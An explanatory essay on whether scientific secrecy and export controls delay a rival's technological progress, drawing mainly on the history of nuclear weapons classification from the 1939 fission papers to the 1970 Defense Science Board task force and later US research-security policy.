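# Scientific secrecy and export controls: do they slow a rival's technological progress?

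## What can be withheld and what counts as delay

Scientific secrecy for national security restricts who may see technical knowledge. Governments impose it legally through classification, in which officials designate information as secret and only people with clearance and a need to know may see it. Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or technical information abroad. Governments have hidden military plans and diplomatic dealings for millennia, but according to Quist's *Introduction to Classification*, they began to classify weapons technology on a wide scale only in the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons became the leading case, and governments now apply the same reasoning to the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

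The argument for both instruments is that they preserve the leader's lead time. A rival that cannot read the leader's results takes longer to build the same weapon, and by then the leader, if it has kept working, has something better. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs), took roughly this view before Congress in October 1945. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, another chapter of Quist's handbook on classification, reproduces his testimony. He said that other nations could repeat the work if they spent the money, labour and time, and that it was "merely a case of relative speed". Judging whether secrecy worked therefore means comparing when the rival built the weapon with when it would have built it without the secrecy.

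### What a state can hold back

A rival can never work out a secret that exists only because somebody chose it, such as the date of an invasion. It must steal the date or wait. Technical knowledge is different, as the physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a Senate committee in 1946. If he thinks of a number and doesn't tell anyone, nobody can discover it. If he keeps quiet about the critical mass of uranium-235 (how much of this rare form of uranium a bomb needs), his refusal to help may annoy other people, but they can still find the answer themselves.

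What a government can refuse to share runs from the very abstract to the very solid:

1. The fact that something works. Before August 1945 few people outside the Manhattan Project could be sure that an atomic bomb would explode. After Hiroshima every government knew.
2. The scientific principle. Plutonium fails in a bomb that fires one piece of metal into another. It works by implosion, in which explosive charges squeeze a hollow plutonium sphere into a critical mass, as Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains.
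3. Measured data, such as the number of neutrons that a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits. A physicist needs that number to judge whether a bomb is possible at all.
4. A design, such as the detailed drawings of the implosion bomb that the United States tested in New Mexico in July 1945.
5. A manufacturing technique. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work, was still releasing very few details of how to fabricate fuel elements for reactors.
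6. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet other laboratories often could not build one without one of his students.
7. Materials or machines: enriched uranium, for instance, or the equipment that enriches it.

Secrecy can cover the first five. It does little about the last, because a rival that knows exactly what it needs may simply buy it, so export controls are used instead. Neither tool fits tacit knowledge neatly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams", so there is no document to withhold. Tacit knowledge can also be built into hardware. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the technique for copying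 DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", and now laboratories buy a machine. Once a skill is built into a machine, a customs officer can stop it at the border, but anyone who gets the machine across has most of the skill.

The first secret on the list is probably the most valuable, and it is also the hardest to keep. An American National Academies panel wrote in 1982 that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence", because other governments can start with confidence once one country has proved the thing feasible. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, the chapter of Quist's handbook that quotes the panel, also gives an example of how much money knowing the right approach could save. The United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead for attacking hardened structures; by one estimate from 1977, a rival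 who knew how the Americans had solved the problem could have done it for about $2 million. But the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, citing the atomic bomb as an example. Its task force wanted classification to focus on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

### How a rival gets it anyway

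Publication is the simplest way for information to get out, and it covers more than journals. *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, Quist's chapter on leakage, counts the outside of a plant, the destination of a shipment and the visible features of a weapon in the field as published, because anyone can see them. Officials must also avoid confirming a good guess. As a policy, the US Department of Energy neither confirms nor denies what the open literature says on classified subjects, because a rival that learns its own result is right can stop checking and move on.

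Independent rediscovery means that a second group finds the withheld result without access to the first group's work. It happens often enough that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in 1922 whether inventions are inevitable. The leaders of the Manhattan Project took it into account when they prepared the Smyth Report, the official public account of the bomb project, published in August 1945. They allowed the release of information that fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This rule assumes that the scientists know what to look for, so it works much better for measurements than for new ideas. Other groups are generally less likely to find a radical advance than the next step in an established line of research.

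Espionage and reverse engineering both start from something the leader has already made. Klaus Fuchs, for example, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, passed documents to the Soviet Union. Reverse engineering requires only a specimen to inspect, such as a weapon in service or a product on sale.

Recruits bring knowledge that papers leave out. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he got one. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses the worry that states seeking a bomb would acquire such knowledge by hiring unemployed Soviet designers.

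Allies share knowledge deliberately. In wartime Britain, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons estimated earlier. *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the bomb project, credits this result with making a nuclear weapon seem possible and strengthening Britain's voice in its talks with the Americans. British scientists then joined the American project, and Fuchs came with them, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* recounts, so the alliance also gave a spy access to the work. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, puts some weight on how much the United States gave the Soviet Union, also an ally, under Lend-Lease, the wartime supply programme. A government can stop knowledge from spreading through allies only with their help. In 1960 the United States,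 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium.

The routes transfer different kinds of knowledge. Stolen documents contain data and drawings, but the Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's material still needed to create an entire nuclear industry and, in Dennis's account, to reinvent working practices that the Americans already had. His most telling example is the Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. It had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two test devices fizzled, and one did not knock down its own tower. But Livermore's designers were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so lack of skill may not be the whole explanation.

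### Lag and delay

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. The lag is the observed time between the leader and the follower reaching the same capability. The delay is the part of that lag which secrecy or controls caused:

delay = the follower's actual date − the date it would have reached without them

Suppose a country tests a weapon five years after the leader did, but would have needed four years even with full access to the leader's papers. The lag is five years, and the delay caused by secrecy is one. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, a lag of about four years. That lag reflects the Soviet Union's later start, the damage of the war and the search for uranium, as well as any time that American secrecy added and espionage saved. The test dates alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

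Nobody observes a delay directly, because each country runs its programme only once. The second date in the formula is hypothetical, the one that would have applied if the leader had published or sold the machines. The delay also depends on the rival, and the same secret can hold one back for years without slowing another. By the later Cold War, the Soviet Union would have learned little from the release of American enrichment methods, because it had long since mastered its own, but a country with no enrichment plant would have learned a great deal.

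Historians and officials make do with substitutes, and each has a characteristic weakness.

The most natural way to measure delay is to compare programmes, but their dates also reflect differences in money, industry and urgency. Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, differed in all three, though both tried to copy the bomb tested in July 1945 and both drew on Fuchs, the British in person and the Soviets through his documents.

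Participants' estimates come from people who know the work but often have a stake in the answer. The Defense Science Board's task force put the average life of a tightly held secret at perhaps five years and advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. It called the first figure a guess, and its members were scientists and engineers who thought the government classified far too much. They were also estimating how long a secret lasts, and a secret can last for decades without delaying a rival who doesn't need it. Quist's handbook suggests assuming that an equally advanced country would need about as much effort to reach a result as the leader did. That estimate is probably too high once the rival knows the result is possible.

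An experiment can sometimes substitute for the missing history. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory gave three young physicists with no weapons background only unclassified information and asked them for a credible bomb design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the experiment's declassified aim. This kind of exercise measures how effective secrecy about design is, but not how long the same team would take to obtain plutonium.

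Rediscoveries with known dates provide firmer evidence because they set an upper limit on the delay. If a second group independently finds a withheld result two years after the first, then withholding it delayed the second group by at most two years, because the first group could not have published the result before finding it. This limit holds only if the second group worked alone. The Defense Science Board used a loose version of this reasoning when it observed that Britain and China were not "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

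### Why the same hindrance can cost a rival a year or nothing

Some tasks in a programme run in parallel, so delaying one may not delay the programme's completion. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gave engineers the standard way to work out whether it will, by comparing the time available for each task with the time it takes. If the two are equal, the task is critical, and delaying it delays the project by a comparable amount. Tasks with time to spare are called "floaters" and can slip to some extent without affecting completion. The critical path is the chain of critical tasks from start to finish.

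A hypothetical bomb programme needs 48 months to produce its fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium for the weapon) and, in parallel, 24 months to design the device. Assembly takes another 6 months and cannot begin until both are ready, so the total is the longer task plus assembly, 48 + 6 = 54 months. The design could take up to 24 months longer without delaying the bomb.

| Hindrance | Material | Design | Assembly | Total | Delay |
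|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 24 | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| 12 extra months on design | 48 | 36 | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| 30 extra months on design | 48 | 54 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| 12 extra months on material | 60 | 24 | 6 | 66 | 12 |

The delays caused by separate hindrances do not add up, either. Adding 30 months to design and 12 to material brings the total to 66 months, a delay of 12 months rather than the 18 that summing the separate delays would give, because the slower material gives the designers more slack. Similarly, a spy who saves this programme a year of design work does not help it finish sooner, because it still has to wait for the material.

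Which task is critical depends on the programme. The United States did not test its uranium bomb before using it in 1945. Dennis attributes this to a shortage of uranium-235, since there would not be enough for a second weapon before January 1946. For the plutonium bomb, the implosion method was in serious doubt until the test. Knowing that a bomb is feasible falls outside the diagram because it affects when a government starts, and not knowing it delays every later task. President Roosevelt authorised early large-scale research only after a scientific committee had told his advisers that a bomb might be built in a reasonable time.

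Real rivals also react. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models the contest as a game in which one side chooses which tasks to obstruct. The other side sees the choice and then finishes as fast as it can, by spending money to speed up tasks or by switching technology. Suppose the invented programme has a second way of making the material, which takes 54 months. The rival would at first choose the original method, which takes 48. If an embargo lengthens that to 60 months, the rival switches, the whole programme takes 60 months, and the delay falls from 12 months to 6. The model treats the length of each task as known, but an outsider usually doesn't know it. Kelley and Walker had already found that when durations are uncertain, as they are in research, it is hard to define how critical a job is. A year lost on design might then matter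 after all, if the material arrived early.

### The net gain in lead

Secrecy slows the country that keeps it as well. Scientists wait for clearances, cannot consult colleagues in other laboratories and get less criticism of their work. What the leader gains is therefore

net gain in lead = the rival's delay − the time that secrecy costs one's own programme

Suppose that, in the example above, secrecy about design adds 12 months to the rival's design work and 3 months to the leader's finishing date. The rival's finishing date doesn't change, so the leader's net gain is minus 3 months. If withholding material delays the rival's finishing date by 12 months and the leader's by 3, the net gain is 9 months. Delays to the leader's work, like delays to the rival's, count only when they fall on its critical path.

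In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission weighed delaying rivals against slower progress at home, though without figures. It withheld reactor data because it believed unfriendly nations would then have to do the work themselves, and it was willing to accept "a measure of slowdown in our own progress" in return. The general opinion in Quist's handbook is that a country far ahead should classify, while one that is level or slightly behind should not, because a country in that position has more to gain from its own speed. The Defense Science Board added that a lead won through secrecy is temporary unless another advance follows it.

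A temporary delay can still be useful if something else changes in the meantime. Quist's handbook repeats a claim that classification helped delay the enrichment programmes of Brazil and South Africa, which gave opponents of the bomb in both countries time to win power and end the work. But South Africa had built six bombs before it gave them up, so the delay did not prevent it from getting the weapon.

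## Why governments classify know-how when the science is published

A government that classifies the details of bomb-making while journals print the physics is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Published science still leaves a rival with a great deal of expensive work.
2. That work costs more and takes longer if the leader withholds its know-how, meaning the designs, techniques and practical knowledge that turn known science into a working product.
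3. The time gained is worth having.
4. The gain is greater than the harm that secrecy does to the leader's own work.

Few people dispute that most of the work remains after the science is published. Frank Spedding, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1949 that the real secret was how to carry out the operations on a large scale, not how the bomb works. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* quotes him in its case for classifying production methods. The historian Alex Wellerstein made a similar point in an interview with D’Agostino (2021). He said that if somebody handed him plutonium in one form and told him that chemistry would turn it into another, he would probably kill himself trying. He considered computer viruses an exception because the written code is already the finished product.

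If most of the work lies in building plants and learning to run them, the case for hiding documents is also weaker, because a rival that has the leader's papers must still do most of that work, and a rival without them is not much worse off. Wellerstein thinks nuclear secrets are worth something, but probably much less than the American system implies. He told D'Agostino that politics, expense, treaties and sabotage usually explain why a country did or did not get the bomb, and that access to written information usually doesn't. He doesn't think it is crazy to argue that secrecy adds some time or expense that diplomats can use, but he finds it hard to establish evidence for that argument.

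The value of the extra time depends on what the leader expects to happen during it, and a few months can decide a war. Classification can also help the leader without delaying the rival, because a rival that uses money and scientists to repeat the leader's measurements cannot use them on another weapon.

Officials usually weigh the harm to their own side one fact at a time, which favours secrecy. As Wellerstein describes the choice from an official's point of view, releasing a technical detail might help a small amount of work in solid-state physics, but it might also help a hostile state, and it can't be undone. Waiting another couple of years seems sensible, and for that one detail it may well be. But officials who reason this way thousands of times end up with an enormous collection of secrets, most of them probably unimportant.

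### What secrecy can still protect

A rival's scientists may have read everything in print and still not know which of it is true. If five articles describe five different ways of solving a problem, the scientists have to test them, and an official who says the third is about right saves them most of that testing. The Department of Energy's policy of not commenting on published claims is meant to prevent this. According to *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, the department also refuses to treat an obscure or poorly documented publication as a reason to release data that would confirm it. One result is that facts anyone can look up stay classified. Wellerstein suspects that in some cases they stay classified only because officials don't know what is on Wikipedia.

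Failed approaches are also worth hiding. Every large programme tries many methods that do not work, and a rival who knows which ones failed can skip them. Quist's handbook adds two other kinds of information worth hiding, which are problems that become obvious only in practice and the operating conditions that matter most in a process. A rival who knows those conditions can see where to concentrate its effort. The leader can publish a success in some detail without revealing any of this.

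Facts that are harmless separately may be revealing together. The Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the bomb project, took this into account in its security manual of November 1945. The manual classified a complete flow sheet for a critical step, with its pressures and temperatures, as Secret, but an incomplete one as only Confidential, the lowest level. Quist, in his chapter *Classification Levels*, interprets the difference as one between the whole description and a fragment. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide, which two officials had censored slightly differently, and by combining them he could sometimes read the full text. The recovered text was usually dull, and he said the typical secret is something like the width of a nozzle.

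A government's interest in a subject can also be a secret. If the leader is the first to see a military use for some branch of science, a rival that learns it is spending money there knows where to look. Secrecy also hides ignorance: the Navy scientist Ross Gunn told a Senate committee in December 1945 that one of the two purposes of secrecy was "to keep the enemy from finding out what you don't know".

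The part of a design that a government keeps secret can be small, as it was with the calutron, an early machine for enriching uranium. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more. In February 1953 the United States declassified much of the design but withheld the curved caps that stopped the machine's high-voltage source from sparking. The Dutch physicist Jacob Kistemaker, who was building a calutron in Amsterdam, had struggled with the sparking and worked out curved caps of his own. An American visitor saw them and said, "Ah, you found it," which confirmed to Kistemaker that his solution was right.

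### Groves and the "no secret" reply

In the late 1940s many atomic scientists said that the bomb's only secret was that it would work, and that everyone had learned this from Hiroshima. They said the rest consisted of facts about nature, which foreign physicists could discover as well as American ones. General Groves and other well-informed officers disagreed. Wellerstein (2015) describes both positions in his replies to readers' comments on *Why spy?*, his blog post about the Los Alamos spies.

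The scientists, in his account, were resisting calls for more secrecy. Their argument is correct if secrecy is meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, and if technology follows from scientific facts open to everyone. Groves's side accepted neither assumption. They thought the bomb depended on many "tricks of the trade" and much industrial know-how, which another country would find laborious to reinvent. They wanted secrecy to increase the resources that country needed, perhaps enough to discourage it, and to delay its success.

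This is Wellerstein's summary, and Groves's own words match it only in part. His remark to Congress in October 1945 that the matter was one of "relative speed" supports the point about time. Later that autumn he gave a Senate committee another reason: the United States would stay ahead if both sides kept their secrets, but if only the Americans published, the other side would eventually discover something the Americans didn't know and overtake them. This argument against one-sided publication doesn't depend on how hard the knowledge is to rediscover. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner made much the same point in 1956, after American and Soviet scientists had compared findings at a conference in Geneva.

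Louis Ridenour supported the scientists' side when he testified in 1946 that anyone can find the critical mass of uranium-235 by experiment. Some of the project's own scientists also doubted that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They said so in a report that Groves received in November 1945 from a committee led by Richard Tolman, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence.

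The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a secret that is certain to come out can still last long enough to be useful. The scientists' argument was stronger for physical constants, which are the same in Moscow as in Chicago, than for factories, which a foreign engineer has to design anew. Whether Groves's argument justifies secrecy depends on how long a lack of know-how delays a rival. A government might reasonably decide that a six-month delay is not worth the clearances, locked laboratories and lost conversations, but a six-year delay probably is.

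### Where the American rules drew the line

For the Smyth Report (which Soviet scientists also used), the leaders of the Manhattan Project set the limit at 15 scientist-years, or fifteen scientists working for a year. Quist knew of no other case in which officials had said how much effort a rival must need to discover a secret for it to be worth keeping. He thought the figure still suitable more than 45 years later, largely because senior officials had accepted it and nobody had overruled it. That makes the figure a precedent but doesn't show that 15 is the right number.

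The Smyth Report then helped define what was still secret. The Manhattan District's manual restricted operating details "not described in the Smyth Report", so officials could settle some questions by checking the report. In 1950 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a joke about this practice, in which a security officer reprimands a scientist for mentioning a secret constant. When the scientist finds the constant in the report, the officer objects that the report gives it in pounds per square inch, and that giving it in kilograms per square centimetre makes it easier for the Russians.

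Tolman's committee had the larger job of recommending what to do with the rest of the project's science. It listed eight considerations in favour of release and three against:

| For release | Against release |
|---|---|
| It would advance general science, or the military or non-military side of nuclear science | It would jeopardise military security |
| It would advance general technology, or the non-military side of nuclear technology (a sixth item appears to cover the military side) | It would weaken the American position in international discussions |
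| People outside the project already substantially knew it | It would jeopardise the American patent position |
| Others could readily get it by theory or minor experiments | |

The committee gave no formula for weighing these against each other, but it said the answer depends on when one expects a war. If war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much of the science. Over perhaps twenty years, the same control would "weaken us disastrously". The committee had combined the third and fourth premises of the argument into a single judgment, which rested on a political forecast that physicists were in no special position to make.

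Officials can classify ordinary information only after deciding that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Congress set a stricter rule in the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 for Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret until officials find that they can publish it without undue risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explains that this information is usually called "born classified" and that the rule applies even to private work done without federal money. In principle, therefore, a physicist who has never held a clearance can produce classified information. In 1979 the government invoked the law to delay publication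 of a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

Restricted Data covers more than the argument about know-how can justify. Constants of nature are not know-how, yet in 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission was still withholding some that reactor designers needed. It did so because they were very difficult to measure, which is Groves's reason applied to pure physics. Wellerstein thinks only about three people drafted and proofread the clause that defined the category.

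### Quist's three questions

Quist's handbook sets out three questions to answer before considering whether a release would do harm: whether the government has the power to control the information, whether adversaries already know it, and whether they could readily obtain it by their own efforts, without spying.

Suppose a government laboratory invents a varnish that keeps park benches from rotting, and a rival parks department wants it. The laboratory needed 200 trials to find the drying schedule, which leaves no trace in the finished coat.

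| Fact | Can the government control it? | Does the rival already know it? | Could the rival readily find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of the bench | No, anyone can see it | Yes | Yes |
| Linseed oil protects wood | No, textbooks print it | Yes | Yes |
| The proportions of the ingredients | Yes | No | Yes, by analysing a scraping |
| The drying schedule | Yes | No | No |

Only the drying schedule, which is the know-how, is worth considering for secrecy. The scientific principle is ruled out immediately. The schedule could also be ruled out without anyone leaking it, if a foreign company began to sell the same varnish with instructions on the tin.

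The proportions are a borderline case. *Classification Levels* allows officials to classify something a rival could work out by straightforward effort, to make the rival spend that effort, but advises against going higher than Confidential. The drying schedule should remain public because its release would not damage national security. The 1982 executive order behind Quist's handbook also prohibited officials from classifying information to restrain competition or to save an agency from embarrassment, so the laboratory could not classify its varnish just to stay ahead in benches.

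The questions are harder to apply to real weapons work because the second and third require knowledge of the rival. Quist advises officials to ask technical experts what has been published or soon will be, and to ask intelligence agencies what the rival has discovered and classified. When a rival keeps its discoveries secret, officials have more difficulty judging which of their own secrets are still worth keeping.

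### The 1970 task force

The Defense Science Board's Task Force on Secrecy, set up in late 1969, told the Secretary of Defense in July 1970 that the Pentagon's classification system needed "major surgery". Its membership makes that criticism hard to attribute to a dislike of weapons. The chairman, Seitz, had warned in 1956 against giving the Soviet Union more than it gave back. Edward Teller, the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, was a member, along with Alexander Flax, William McMillan, William McLean, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina, Robert Sproull and Gerald Tape. They consulted the physicists Wigner and Luis Alvarez, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

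In the body of the report, the task force offered its average of five years for a tightly held secret only as a guess. In the covering letter, however, it "found" it unlikely that classified information would remain secure for as long as five years, and more reasonable to assume one, so quoting the letter alone presents a guess as a result. The two statements also don't quite agree, since an average of five years means that some secrets last longer.

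The task force also saw little to gain from classifying basic research, and noted that the Pentagon already classified almost none. It thought most exploratory development should be open too, with formal approval required for any exception. Secrecy made most sense near the "blueprint" stage, when spending becomes substantial and a weapon with a long lead time is on its way to deployment. The reasoning is commercial, since the drawings and techniques used at this stage are what a company keeps from its competitors, and they are closer to craft than to science. Once the weapon is in service, the task force thought, too many people know about it for tight control, so officials should concentrate on hiding its weaknesses.

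The members also thought the government would benefit from reducing the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent", both by classifying less and by setting time limits, generally between one and five years. Under the rules at the time, much of the Top Secret technical material took twelve years to become public. A smaller stock of secrets would be easier to guard properly. The figure did not apply to war plans, intelligence sources or negotiations, some of which the task force was content to keep secret for a long time. Some members preferred complete openness. The group as a whole thought this might do more good than harm, even if the United States did it alone, but that the country would not accept it.

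These were expert judgments, not measurements. The task force gave no sample of secrets with the dates rivals learned them, which it would have needed to calculate an average lifetime, and no count of documents to support the 90 percent figure. It said that it lacked the time and staff to explore the whole field, and that it had looked closely at how classification worked in only a few cases. It did not consider the financial cost of security measures. Its evidence was a handful of examples, including how quickly the Soviet Union learned about the wartime bomb project, and some fields of American technology that it thought openness had helped. The bomb was the most sought-after secret of the century, so the Soviet example is weak evidence of how long an average secret lasts.

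The task force also wrote that barriers work best against "restrained friends or against incompetents", and assumed that neither is a serious threat. That assumption was fair for the arms race with Moscow, but it is a poor one for nuclear proliferation, where the worry is often about the kind of rival the task force expected secrecy to stop, a country with few experts and no enrichment plant.

Quist objected to a narrower point, the task force's view that the Confidential level was probably useless for most research and development because it impeded the normal flow of information without preventing leaks. *Classification Levels* calls this "rather puzzling" and suggests that poor enforcement might be to blame, since Department of Energy staff take Confidential nuclear information very seriously. Both Quist and the task force could be right, because they were describing different agencies.

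### Open research and the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, the Pentagon tried to restrict what foreign students and scientists could hear in classrooms and at conferences. A National Academies panel replied that openness in science makes a country more secure in the long run. In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, if national security requires controlling the results of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

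The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. This is close to the task force's proposal to keep science open and control manufacturing know-how. The directive also rules out a middle category of unclassified research that an agency would rather not see published. American export regulations similarly exempt technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so.

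NSDD-189 was apparently still in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service described it as current policy in 2006, and Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a lawyers' commentary from early 2026, still called it current. But the commentary also says the directive's central idea, that open university research is an advantage rather than a vulnerability, is under pressure, mainly because of China.

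So far, the US government has put more pressure on research partnerships and funding than on publication. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced more spot checks of research awards and automated vetting for foreign influence (Edwards, 2026, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*). In August it gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains the law behind the audits, in which Congress barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that a university carries out with any institution on an official list, unless an official grants a waiver. The list has 130 entries, most of them Chinese, and has included prominent civilian universities since July 2026.

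None of this makes a published result secret. A physicist in Beijing can still read the paper, though an American colleague may lose a grant for writing it with her. The funding ban is also consistent with NSDD-189, which prohibits restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The ban can interrupt the learning that passes between people who work together, which classification did little to prevent. American laboratories may also lose good collaborators. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published the same August, calls for protecting sensitive science without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". Tolman's committee had to strike the same balance in 1945.

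## Withholding the first discoveries about fission, 1939 to 1945

People who argue for hiding know-how assume that basic science will become public. During the Second World War, physicists nevertheless tried to keep some of it secret by withholding results about nuclear fission. Enough German and Soviet records are now open to check what effect this had.

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more neutrons, and enough of them split other uranium nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. In January 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could sustain one.

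### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his attempt to arrange this. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to Szilard's first appeal.

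On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that fission might lead to bombs and that a cable asking for silence might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention any wish for secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

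The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into asking the journal to wait. When they heard about the French note, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each fission releases, which a chain reaction depends on.

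On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a fission research team in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

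Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, so losing priority might cost his team the money to develop it. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. Science Service, an American news agency, had also wrongly reported that the Washington team saw the neutrons first, in February. That team had seen only a weak after-effect of fission that could not sustain a chain reaction, but the French concluded that the secret was already out. The official American account, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter published in the *Physical Review* but sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

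On 7 April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". The same day his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which the journal printed on 22 April. The Columbia group then released its own papers.

Weart calls this a disastrous failure, because the April paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. The timing makes this doubtful for Germany. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, date the first expert meeting to 24 April. That leaves two days for physicists in Göttingen to read *Nature* and write to the ministry, and for officials to forward the letter and call the meeting. By their account, after the March note the head of army research had already told his staff to collect everything on fission. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium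 Project* also names two people who informed the army, the chemist Paul Harteck and, a little later, the industrial physicist Nikolaus Riehl, a former student of Hahn.

Withholding the paper in April would probably have delayed German interest by weeks or months at most. It might also have slowed Britain, where the paper prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn his government. Under Szilard's plan, however, Thomson would probably have seen the manuscript.

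### What the Americans held back

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard began with his own work. When he sent a manuscript to the editor of the *Physical Review* on 6 February, he wrote that the government had shown some interest in the subject and that somebody should consult it first (Szilard, 1940). The government gave little help, and at a meeting of its uranium committee in April an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had the most to lose.

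| Result | Author and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear reactor could probably work | Szilard, February 1940 | Withheld |
| How strongly uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson, April 1940 | Withheld |
| How weakly carbon absorbs neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | Withheld |
| Common uranium can turn into a new element that should fission | Turner, May 1940 | Withheld |
| Element 93 (neptunium) | McMillan and Abelson, June 1940 | Published |
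| Element 94 (plutonium) | Seaborg and colleagues, January and March 1941 | Withheld until 1946 |

The one published result, a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, caused the most trouble. Louis Turner at Princeton had predicted that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change in steps into a new element that could fission. He did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper, but on 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the Berkeley letter, which reported the first step, the production of element 93. McMillan and Abelson had not seen any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

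The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was already setting up a review of journal papers through the National Research Council. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the start of June. Editors sent papers on fission to Breit's subcommittee, which circulated them by post, cleared the harmless ones for publication and withheld the rest. Participation was voluntary, and Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the journal's editor had 18 withheld letters and articles ready for print in March 1946.

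Withholding Turner's paper gained very little time. In the summer of 1940, within about three months of Turner, the German theorist Carl-Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out for himself that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element that could serve as an explosive. He thought it was element 93. By July or August the Berkeley letter, which the Americans had failed to withhold, had reached Berlin, and the Germans learned from it that the useful element was 94.

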